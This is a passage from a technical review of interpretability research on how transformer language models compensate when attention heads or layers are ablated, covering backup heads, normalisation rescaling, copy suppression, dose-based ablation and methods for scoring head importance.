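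When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, changes in later attention layers accounted for much more of the response. By layer 22 the MLP response was more predictive than the attention response, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from the MLP layers. So the 92% figure, which looks like the best evidence for the Hydra effect, comes from a layer where other attention layers compensated very little.

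The evidence is also coarse, because McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, on one kind of task in one model. When a layer's contribution rises, the increase may come from one head or several, and the heads may differ between prompts. They leave open whether the compensating layer restores only the lost logit or also other information the ablated layer had supplied. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) later studied single heads and ordinary text.

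Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that readings through the unembedding get less reliable the further a layer is from the output. They think this is why all the compensating components found in earlier work are in late layers. To avoid the problem, they change a downstream component inside the already altered model and measure its total effect there.

### Whether dropout is the cause

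Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, because a network that loses random parts during training does better with spares. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout or related methods that skip whole layers at random, and the model still compensated.

McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the hypothesis. It rules out dropout as the general cause, since compensation can arise without it, but dropout may still have caused some of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Testing that would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

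A more recent result makes dropout look even less promising. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, with no ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer's output partly opposed the output of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions). When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match, much as in the toy erasure function.

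The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively suggest that these models show less opposition between layers because their architectures include dropout. But the model families differ in many other ways, and opposition between neighbouring layers isn't the same as a backup head.

It is hard to see why a model trained without dropout would learn to compensate for ablation. Nobody ablates its layers in normal use, so the spare capacity looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components, a kind of natural dropout, and that backups help the model when this happens, but they did not test this. Erasure needs no such explanation, because a layer that always subtracts a share of earlier layers' output will subtract less when that output is smaller. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair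 in general works this way.

### Which layer is responsible

McGrath and colleagues also ask whether an answer should be credited to the attention layer that produced it in the intact model or to the components that would have compensated if that layer were removed. Philosophers call this problem pre-emption.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives a standard case. Two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him. B was ready to fire but held back when he saw A pull the trigger. A clearly caused the death, but if A had not fired, B would have killed the dictator anyway. Under the simplest test, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it, so A does not count as a cause. An experimenter who ablates a component and measures the total effect is applying the same test.

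In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) classes both backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption rather than overdetermination, in which two assassins both fire and hit. In cases of pre-emption, researchers can ablate the components they have found and look for new ones, as Wang and colleagues did, but they have no obvious place to start with overdetermination. Mueller adds that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, where the contributions of several components usually add up, so each has a measurable effect.

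He also writes that a simple ablation would find the primary component and miss only the backup. That is true only when the backup is imperfect. If B fully compensates for A, removing A changes nothing, so the ablation misses A too. Not all eight backup name movers fit his account, either. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and in an earlier layer than the third, so removing the name movers can't change their outputs.

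Outcomes alone don't distinguish the two kinds of case. *Causes and Explanations* illustrates this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. A causal model that includes only the throws and whether the bottle breaks can't show whether both rocks hit it at once or Suzy's hit first. The model also needs variables for which rock hit. In a language model, the components' direct effects in the intact run provide similar information.

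The philosopher David Lewis tried to fix the simple test by applying it step by step. Once A's bullet is in the air, B has already decided not to fire, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A. No such chain leads from B to the death. But chains can give absurd results. Mueller retells the case of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, so by Lewis's rule the boulder caused his survival. Mueller expects the same problem in neural networks, where an early component can strongly affect a later one that strongly affects the output, even though changing the early component barely changes the output.

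The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of an actual cause avoids the need for chains. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, state it formally. Suppose that $X = x$ and the outcome both occurred. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause if there are some alternative value $x'$ and some set $W$ of other variables for which the outcome fails under

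$$do(X = x',\; W = w(u))$$

where $w(u)$ are the values that $W$ actually had. $X$ may consist of several variables, but none of them may be superfluous. For the assassins, let $W$ be the fact that B did not fire. With that held fixed, the dictator survives if A doesn't shoot, so A's shot is a cause. B's taking aim is not, because A's shot kills the dictator whether B aims or not.

This is almost the formula for the direct effect, which is the special case where $W$ contains every other component. So under this definition, the layer that acted gets the credit for an answer. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) similarly notes that fixing everything off a path at its actual value isolates causation along that path. The direct effect is of limited use to someone who wants to delete a component, because the component's backups will respond once it is gone. The total effect is the right measure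 for that purpose.

However, holding everything fixed is often too strict. It assigns no importance to the duplicate-token heads, because they act only through other heads. A smaller $W$ that freezes the backups and lets the rest of the circuit respond would capture their effect, but there are far too many possible sets to try. Woydt and colleagues present a method that finds every actual cause and show that it is practical for graphs of up to 15 nodes, far fewer than the 144 heads in GPT-2 small.

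*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages over many choices of which later components to hold at their intact values. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the name movers scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74 when nothing was held fixed. With the averaging, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The name movers' low score without the averaging is what one would expect when backups can respond. The backups' score changed much less and was sizeable both times, which suggests that as a group they contribute a fair amount even while the name movers are working.

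## How a model compensates for a removed head

GPT-2 small keeps most of its logit difference after it loses its name mover heads. Several mechanisms can produce such a result. People tend to call all of them redundancy, but only some involve anything like a backup component. It also helps to separate them because they produce different results in ablations and direct-effect measurements.

### Four kinds of redundancy

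Take a head A that adds 3 to the logit difference, and some later component B.

| What B does | B's direct effect, A intact | Change from ablating B alone | Change from ablating A alone | B's direct effect, A ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same job as A all the time | +3 | −3 | −3 | +3 |
| Stays dormant until A is gone | 0 | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Works against A and relaxes when A is gone | −2 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
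| Stays the same, but the final normalisation rescales it | +3 | about −3 | slightly smaller than −3 | +3, or slightly more after rescaling |

Duplicate heads that are always active are easy to find. Their contributions to the residual stream add up, so ablating either head removes its full 3 points. They become hard to find only when something after them saturates. For instance, a later head may attend to the right name whether it receives a signal once or twice, or the model may still rank the right answer first with 3 points fewer. In such cases, ablating either head alone shows no effect.

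The dormant and opposing components correspond, respectively, to McGrath and colleagues' toy cases of self-repair and erasure. Ablating A gives the same result for both, so a search for heads whose contribution rises after an ablation will return both. Only the dormant component is a backup head in the strict sense, and distinguishing the two requires measuring their contributions in the intact model.

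With rescaling, no component's output changes. Every direct effect stays the same when measured with the normalisation's divisor held fixed, yet the answer's score falls by less than A's contribution.

### Single heads on ordinary text

The first studies of compensation used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda instead ran the open model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text from The Pile, its training set. They ablated one head at a time by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, and measured the logit of the correct next token. They defined self-repair as the total effect minus the head's own direct effect. This equals the compensatory effect of McGrath and colleagues plus any change from the normalisation.

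Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so the comparison between models used averages over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. In the GPT-2, Llama and Pythia models, the rest of the model compensated for the ablation of many later-layer heads, but on average only partly, so ablating these heads still did some damage.

The amount of repair varies much more between individual tokens than the averages show. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of a few heads in the smaller Pythia-410M. There was hardly any repair on some tokens, while on others it exceeded the head's original contribution, which means that the model did better on those tokens without the head. One head often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect correlated poorly with the damage from ablating the head. McGrath and colleagues had found the same poor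 correlation for whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had hoped to get cleaner results by ablating single heads, but they did not.

Some of the irregularity in self-repair may come from how it is measured. The subtraction includes every downstream change, including damage to later components that relied on the ablated head. When a helpful head's self-repair is negative, Rushing and Nanda call it breakage and set it aside, but an average can still mix repair with breakage. The measure is also of little use for heads that act only through other heads, such as the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit, because they have no direct effect to repair.

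Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is acceptable if the goal is only to find which heads belong in a circuit, because heads differ greatly in importance. If one head matters ten times as much as the next and repair hides 70% of its effect, its measured importance is still three times that of the next head. Borderline heads are harder to judge, especially since the amount of repair varies a lot from head to head.

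### Rescaling by the final normalisation

They had expected nearly all of the repair to come from attention heads and MLP layers. But a good deal of it came from the normalisation before the unembedding. If an ablated head has nothing after it except the final normalisation, the change in a logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

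where $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the divisor before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. The first term is the repair. It amplifies the logit that was already there.

Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 1 of it, and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, so that $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. The other components contribute 9, which the normalisation now turns into 9.18. The logit falls by 0.82 instead of 1, so a 2% rescaling has hidden 18% of the head's contribution. For a weaker head the distortion can be far worse. If the head had contributed only 0.2 and the rescaling were the same, the remaining 9.8 would become 9.996, and the head would seem to do almost nothing. (A weak head will usually change the divisor less, so this is close to a worst case.)

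The same rescaling affects logit differences less. The average difference in the IOI task is 3.56. If a head that contributes 1 is removed, rescaling raises the remaining 2.56 to 2.61, which hides about 5% of the head's contribution.

The divisor shrinks because a head that strongly promotes the right token usually writes in a similar direction to the rest of the stream. Removing its output therefore shortens the stream, and substituting output from unrelated text doesn't restore the lost length. Rushing and Nanda checked this on one late head in Pythia-160M, again on the tokens where it had its largest direct effects. The divisor shrank on 91% of them when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, on 99% when it was replaced with an average, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero.

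Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so no later component can respond when a head in the last layer is removed, and any compensation must come from the final normalisation. Setting one such head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping to raise it.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda calculated the repair from normalisation as a share of the removed head's direct effect. They limited this share to between 0 and 100% on each token, then averaged to get about 30%. Without the limits, the percentages were too extreme to interpret. The paper and the usual summaries describe the result as the share of self-repair that normalisation accounts for, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1, total repair of 0.6 and normalisation repair of 0.3, normalisation repairs 30%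 of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise estimate, which seems right.

### Neurons that stop opposing

McGrath and colleagues had found that late MLP layers lower the correct token's logit less after an ablation. Because an MLP layer's output is a sum over several thousand neurons, Rushing and Nanda could look for the neurons responsible. In the mechanism they call anti-erasure, a neuron lowers the correct token's logit in response to an earlier head, and lowers it less when that head is ablated.

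In one experiment, researchers ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. For each of the tokens where this layer repaired the most, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. In most cases, that neuron had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually supported the right answer, sometimes strongly. Measuring only the whole layer would therefore have made it look like a backup that helped more after the ablation, when the largest single change was often a neuron suppressing the right answer less.

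A few neurons can do much of the compensating. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the most active of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of a removed head's direct effect. But which neurons compensate depends on the text. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens, so there is no fixed set to list in a circuit.

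The top neurons also do not account for all of the repair. Roughly 60% of the neurons in the layer hardly changed, and the other 40% changed by small amounts in both directions, which largely cancelled. For example, if a layer's neurons gain 1.5 in total and lose 0.7, the net repair is 0.8, and the gains of the strongest few can easily add up to more than that. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was, on average, an opponent in the intact model.

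### Copy suppression

Attention heads can weaken their suppression in the same way. The best understood example is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains what this head does on ordinary text. In the paper's example, "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war", but earlier components tend to predict a word that has already occurred, here "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

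Much of this can be read off the head's weights. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 96% of tokens, a query made from the prediction of a token matches that token's key better than any other.

To estimate how much of the head's work this covers, the team kept only its attention to earlier tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, and only the part of its output that lowers those tokens' own logits. The stripped-down head preserved 77% of the original's direct effect on the model's predictions. Head 10.7 scored highest, but similar stripping preserved more than half of the effect for many other late heads. The explanation therefore fits head 10.7 best, but by a smaller margin than the 77% alone suggests.

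On the Mary and John prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", and 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers it. Without the name movers there is less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much this matters by ablating the name movers and comparing each later component's contribution to the logit difference before and after, $x_c$ and $y_c$. A component's share of the self-repair is

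$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative name movers together accounted for 39%. (According to the text, all three name movers were ablated, but a caption mentions only those in layer 9, which would be two.) The remaining 61% is the net change in everything else, including the backup heads.

Backup heads seem to react to the same signal in the opposite way to negative heads. When a name mover predicts "Mary", the backup heads attend less to "Mary" and the negative heads attend more. Backup heads raise the logit of the name they attend to and negative heads lower it, so both help compensate when the name movers are removed. This explains the backups better than a list of heads that become more active after an ablation. It is still incomplete, because the team found that the later heads did not respond mainly to the part of the name movers' output that directly encodes the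 predicted name.

Weaker suppression can raise a negative head's contribution only as far as zero, but Wang and colleagues saw head 10.7's contribution turn positive. One possible reason is that, without the name movers, the head attends more to "John" and suppresses that name instead.

The two negative heads also compensate for each other. If 10.7 is removed, the unwanted prediction is still in the residual stream that 11.10 reads, so 11.10 suppresses it more.

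The 39% figure comes from GPT-2 small on one task, and it is less clear how far the result carries over to larger models. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in several model families, including the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, where they were weaker. On the IOI task, the Llama-2 heads didn't divide into name movers and negative heads.

### Ablation as a dose

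Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation generally comes from later components opposing an earlier one less, not from anything switching on after the ablation. In their view, the later components always oppose the earlier one in fixed proportion to its signal, so removing part of the signal also removes part of the opposition. A normal ablation can't show this because it compares only two states of the model, so they vary the strength of the signal in steps.

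Their main task is to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families), they found one or two neurons that carry 53 to 57% of the verdict, and call them the core. Let $a$ be a core neuron's value on a statement, $a'$ its value on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint. The experimenter sets the neuron to

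$$a(\lambda) = m + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, so the model is unchanged. At $\lambda = 0$ its value is midway between its normal value and its partner's, and it carries no information about whether the statement is true. At $\lambda = -1$ it has its partner's value, which indicates the wrong verdict.

Ordinary ablations also fall somewhere on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose where. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the activation to zero is a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal. On the false statement, the dose is +1.5, which makes the correct signal stronger than normal. Ahmad and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies found self-repair so noisy. That is plausible, but they didn't run the obvious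 check, which is to repeat Rushing and Nanda's measurements on ordinary text with the dose controlled.

With the core held at some dose, they then measure how much a later component contributes. They give it the value it would have on the partner statement and see how far the model's preference for the right verdict falls. The claim is that this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

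Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the component reacts to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative $\gamma$ a counterweight and one with positive $\gamma$ a relay. A relay passes on the core's signal, so its contribution falls when the core is damaged.

One late neuron in the Mistral model has an own value of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. In the intact model it contributes −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79, which counts quite strongly against the right verdict. It contributes −0.39 when the core is neutral and about zero when the core is reversed. The neuron gives the right verdict almost no support anywhere in this range, yet an ablation study would measure a gain of 0.4 from neutralising the core or 0.8 from reversing it. The neuron starts to support the right verdict only when the core is pushed beyond a full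 reversal.

The components are mostly single neurons, plus some of the directions in which heads and MLP layers write. Ahmad and colleagues chose them because their output makes words such as "true" and "fake" more or less likely. Of the 81 components that come after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The abstract presents all 68 as following the law, but the test checks only whether the slope differs from zero, so a component with a curved response could also pass.

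The response is roughly linear up to a full reversal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two doses tested later, ½ and −½, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the response bends slightly. Beyond a full reversal, the response levels off and most components no longer fit the line.

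They also found that slopes tend to be larger where the weights make the later component read the direction in which the core writes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models). This supports the idea that the coupling is a permanent feature of the network, but less strongly than it seems to, because this alignment is just as closely related to the component's contribution in the intact model.

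Normalisation played almost no role here. In three of the four models, Ahmad and colleagues calculated that it could account for at most 4.5% of the most prominent counterweight's response. A positive rescaling also can't change a head's contribution from opposing to supporting, which happened at high doses in all three. This doesn't contradict the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, because swapping in the partner's value doesn't shorten the residual stream the way deleting a head does. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not cover deletions.

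### The dose account on GPT-2 small

They then applied the method to the IOI task, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapping the two names to make the partner prompt. Ten heads from the circuit literature come late enough in the model to respond. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes.

Head 10.7 dominates, with a slope of −0.89. The next is 11.2 at −0.13, the backup head whose removal had cost Wang and colleagues' circuit the most. The remaining name mover, 10.0, also has a small negative slope, so a primary head can partly back up the others. (One of the seven, 11.6, appears in the preprint as a backup name mover but isn't among Wang and colleagues' eight.)

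Three heads didn't fit this pattern. The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because it reacts to the name movers largely through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the core, the response became linear. The other two, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response, although both are on the original list of backup heads. Wang and colleagues had selected backups by their contribution after the ablation, without requiring that it had risen. They had also noted that 10.1 and 10.6 already resembled name movers in the intact model, so these two heads may be weak duplicates that are always active.

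### A switch or a slope

Suppose a backup head contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 when the core is fully reversed. If the head switches on once the signal drops below some level, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If the head instead responds in proportion to the drop, its contribution should rise steadily.

| Dose $\lambda$ | 1 | ½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
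| Proportional response | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Switch at $\lambda$ = ¼ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Distinguishing these possibilities requires measurements at intermediate doses as well as at the two ends. The roughly straight lines are good evidence against a switch that flips at the same dose on every prompt.

They are weaker evidence against switches in general, because each point is an average over several hundred pairs of prompts. If every prompt had its own switching point, spread evenly between 1 and −1, a fraction $(1-\lambda)/2$ of the switches would have flipped at dose $\lambda$. The average contribution would be $2 \times (1-\lambda)/2 = 1 - \lambda$, which is exactly the top row of the table. Distinguishing a proportional head from a collection of switches would require response curves for individual prompts.

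The intact model matters most for the claim that the opposition existed before the head was removed, but it is one of the points the line predicts worst. When Ahmad and colleagues left it out and predicted it from the other four doses, the median error was 18% of the range, compared with about 9% for the doses in the middle. Some of the extra error is normal, since fitted lines predict less accurately at their ends.

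Even if the lines are right, the word "opposition" fits some heads better than others. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" in the intact model, so it opposes the name movers in the ordinary sense. The proportional head in the table has an own value of 1 and a slope of −1, so it contributes nothing in the intact model and is dormant. Its negative slope means only that it contributes more as the name movers contribute less, which is the original meaning of "backup head". Ahmad and colleagues add that the increase appears to be gradual, and that dormant and opposing components may differ only in where their lines start.

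The work is a preprint, and its evidence comes only from GPT-2 small on the IOI task and from one true-or-false task with a one-word answer. It makes a good case that many compensating components respond gradually. Its claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes beyond the evidence, because much of the self-repair comes from normalisation when researchers delete heads on ordinary text.

### Why models compensate at all

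These findings don't explain why training would produce this compensation. There is little direct evidence that it develops as a backup against dropout or against components that break during training. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair had a purpose, but the normalisation result made them doubt it. Ablation puts a model into states that may never arise from any input, so some of the compensation could be a side effect of the arithmetic with no function in normal use.

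"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" also suggests a more ambitious possible explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines the prediction represented in the residual stream. Under this hypothesis, many heads could copy a name to the final position. The first head to do so would also write a signal that suppresses copying by later heads. If that head were ablated, the signal would be missing and a later head would copy the name.

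There is some evidence that heads respond to a sign that the job is already done. When researchers gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started to copy names. However, this amounts to setting everything in between to zero, so it has the same problem as any drastic ablation. The researchers also found heads that react to their own output. For one head in GPT-2 medium, adding its output back to its input reduced its direct effect, and adding more reduced it further. But other heads became stronger, which we wouldn't expect if they were responding to a sign that the job is done.

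Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. They observe informally that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads. S-inhibition heads depend on a specific sequence of earlier steps, which doesn't look like a series of interchangeable improvements. The hypothesis may hold only for simple tasks that many heads can do, such as copying a name. It is compatible with the dose account, since a sign that fades gradually would produce a sloping line.

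Some explanations for negative heads don't involve repair. McDougall and colleagues propose that these heads reduce overconfidence. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 was enough to turn GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, although this could be a side effect of something else. Another possibility is that early heads learn to repeat words too readily and later heads learn to correct them. A third is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read and predict tokens, which pushes it towards repeating the current token. This can't be the whole reason, because negative heads also occur in models with separate matrices.

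If any of these is right, the 39% of self-repair on the IOI task that comes from negative heads needs no separate explanation, because a head that corrects overconfident copying will do less when there is less copying to correct. McDougall and colleagues suggest examining copies of a model saved during training to see whether negative heads appear at the same time as the copying they suppress.

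## How the importance of a head is scored

Researchers had already singled out most of the heads discussed so far, often by studying one task by hand. For a new model or a new behaviour there is no such list, so the usual first step is to give every head an importance score and look at the heads that score highest. A basic version works like this:

1. Choose a set of prompts on which the model shows the behaviour.
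2. Choose a metric, such as the logit difference.
3. Choose a replacement for a head's output, such as zeros or the head's output on another prompt.
4. Run the model on a prompt and record the metric.
5. Run it again with one head's output replaced, let everything after that head respond, and record the change in the metric.
6. Do this for every head and every prompt, average the changes for each head, and rank the heads.

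Let $f_p(z)$ be the metric on prompt $p$ when the head's output is $z$. If $z_p$ is the normal output and $z'_p$ the replacement, the head's score over $n$ prompts is

$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\big[f_p(z'_p) - f_p(z_p)\big]$$

This is an average total effect, so any compensation by later components has already reduced it.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a head's effect. If a head raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its changes average to zero. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 2, but random fluctuations then no longer cancel, so heads with no consistent effect get positive scores. A head that matters on only a few prompts scores low with either method. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) saw a few components on the IOI task that responded only to one particular name. Averaging over many names makes such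 components look unimportant.

The procedure takes one run per head for each prompt, plus one unaltered run per prompt. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, that is 145,000 runs, which is manageable for a model this small. The number of runs becomes unmanageable with larger models and smaller components. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a 1,024-token prompt, treating each neuron as separate at each position.

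### The first head rankings

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) applied this procedure to an English-to-French translation model. Its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match human ones. The intact model scored 36.05. Removing a single head changed the score by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for 4 of those 8 the score rose.

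Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification matters because the effects of removing single heads don't add up. If the heads were independent, removing all 96 self-attention heads in the encoder would raise BLEU by about 2.6, the sum of the changes measured when each was removed alone. But when the team removed 80% of these heads together (about 77), starting with the least important, BLEU fell by about six points to around 30. At most 8 of the removed heads had a significant effect alone.

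They also pruned heads from all parts of the model at once. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads without noticeable damage, and BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, could lose about 40%. Beyond those levels, performance dropped sharply. Choosing which heads to prune first by a score computed from gradients was faster and gave better results than ordering them by the measured change from removing each head alone. One likely reason is that most of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero, so their order was largely arbitrary.

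Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned much further with a different method. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training an English–Russian translation model with a penalty on the number of open gates. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. On one dataset they could remove 38 of the 48 encoder heads with a loss of 0.15 BLEU. On a simpler dataset of film subtitles, they could remove all but 4 with a loss of 0.25 BLEU.

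The last heads to be removed had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject. (Kadem and Zheng write in their review that Voita and colleagues found the neighbouring-word heads to be among the least important, but the original paper reports the opposite.) As the number of heads shrank, some functions moved to the remaining heads, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track syntax.

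Neither study shows that most heads do nothing. Michel and colleagues could remove most heads without noticeable damage, but only one at a time, while the rest of the model could compensate. Voita and colleagues could remove most heads together, but they kept training the encoder, so the surviving heads could have learned the lost functions. They froze the decoder, the part that produces the translation, so that the functions could not move there. The extra heads also seem to help during training. When Voita and colleagues trained models from scratch with the same small sets of heads, those models did worse than the pruned ones. With the smallest set, the model trained from scratch scored 28.41 BLEU and the pruned model scored 28.90.

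Some heads may still be unnecessary. *Specialization of softmax attention heads (2026)* studies a simplified mathematical model of attention in which pruning can leave roughly one head per hidden feature of the data without much loss. However, the heads in this model do a single well-defined job, and nobody knows how many such features a language model has.

### What each replacement removes

Michel and colleagues used zeros, and most later work uses something else. The choice determines which part of a head's output the score measures.

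| Replacement | What it removes | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | everything the head writes | later layers may never have received such an input |
| Noise (the head's output after random noise on the input embeddings) | whatever the noise happens to destroy | the same, and the results are noisy |
| Mean over a set of prompts | what varies across the set | the average may resemble no real output |
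| Resample (the head's output on another prompt) | what differs between the two prompts | it adds the other prompt's information |
| Optimal constant | what no fixed output could supply | it has to be found for each head and task |

Suppose a head raises the logits of all names by 4 because a name should come next, and raises the logit of the right name by another 1. If the metric is the probability of the right name, zero ablation counts both contributions. Mean ablation over prompts with many different names keeps most of the 4 and removes most of the 1. Miller and colleagues prefer mean ablation and resampling for this reason.

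Resampling can have a larger effect than removal. If a head adds 1 to the logit difference for "Mary" and its replacement comes from a prompt where "John" is the answer, the head contributes −1 instead, and the logit difference falls by 2 before anything downstream responds. A replacement from a prompt with three unrelated names would contribute about 0, so the difference would fall by about 1. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, these replacements are doses of −1 and about 0.

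Optimal ablation uses the constant that damages the metric least. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, derives this constant for a single hidden unit by approximating the loss (the error that training minimises) with a quadratic curve. If the unit's activation on prompt $s$ is $a_s$, and the loss there has slope $g_s$ and curvature $k_s$, the best constant is

$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s (k_s a_s - g_s)}{\sum_s k_s}$$

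Suppose two prompts have activations 0 and 4, zero slopes, and a loss three times as curved on the second prompt. The mean is 2, but the best constant is (1 × 0 + 3 × 4)/4 = 3, because errors on the second prompt raise the loss more. When all the slopes are zero and all the curvatures are equal, the formula gives the mean. A head's output is a vector, so finding the best constant is harder, but the same principle applies. Zero and the mean over all prompts are also constants, so a head's measured damage under optimal ablation can't be higher than under zero or mean ablation on the same prompts.

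Asiaee also shows that a score can depend on irrelevant details of a network. Some pruning methods rank units by how much their activations vary. In networks with the ReLU activation function, multiplying a unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes, but it makes the variance 100 times larger. After random rescalings of this kind, the sets of units that such a ranking kept overlapped by 0.35, compared with about 0.33 by chance. The same problem can arise with heads, because doubling $W_V$ and halving $W_O$ leaves a head's output unchanged. A score should therefore use the output after $W_O$.

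### Corrupting a head or restoring it

With two matched prompts, an experimenter can patch in either direction. Noising runs the model on the original prompt and gives one head its output from the corrupted prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and gives one head its output from the original. If $z$ and $z'$ are the head's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, the two effects are

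$$\text{noising} = f_{\text{orig}}(z') - f_{\text{orig}}(z), \qquad \text{denoising} = f_{\text{corr}}(z) - f_{\text{corr}}(z')$$

Researchers often divide a head's patching effect by the gap between the two unpatched runs. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the original prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, a gap of 4. If corrupting a head lowers the 3 to 2.4, its noising effect is 15% of the gap. If restoring the same head raises the −1 to 0.6, its denoising effect is 40%. The percentages differ because noising tests whether the behaviour depends on the head while everything else works, whereas denoising tests how much of the behaviour the head's signal can restore when everything else lacks that signal.

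Both directions also apply to whole circuits, which gives four possible tests. Miller and colleagues set them out as follows:

| Prompt | Parts replaced | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | circuit | performance collapses |
| Corrupted | circuit | performance returns |
| Original | everything else | performance stays |
| Corrupted | everything else | performance stays poor |

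The second and third tests both measure whether the circuit is enough, but the second is easier to pass because the restored outputs also reach components outside the circuit. Information from the original prompt can therefore travel along connections that the circuit does not include.

### A first-order estimate

Gradients make it possible to estimate every head's score at once. The gradient $\nabla f(z)$ lists how fast the metric changes with each entry of the head's output. For a small change in the output, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

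$$f(z') \approx f(z) + (z' - z)^\top \nabla f(z)$$

Subtracting $f(z)$ leaves the estimated effect of patching:

$$\hat{I} = (z' - z)^\top \nabla f(z)$$

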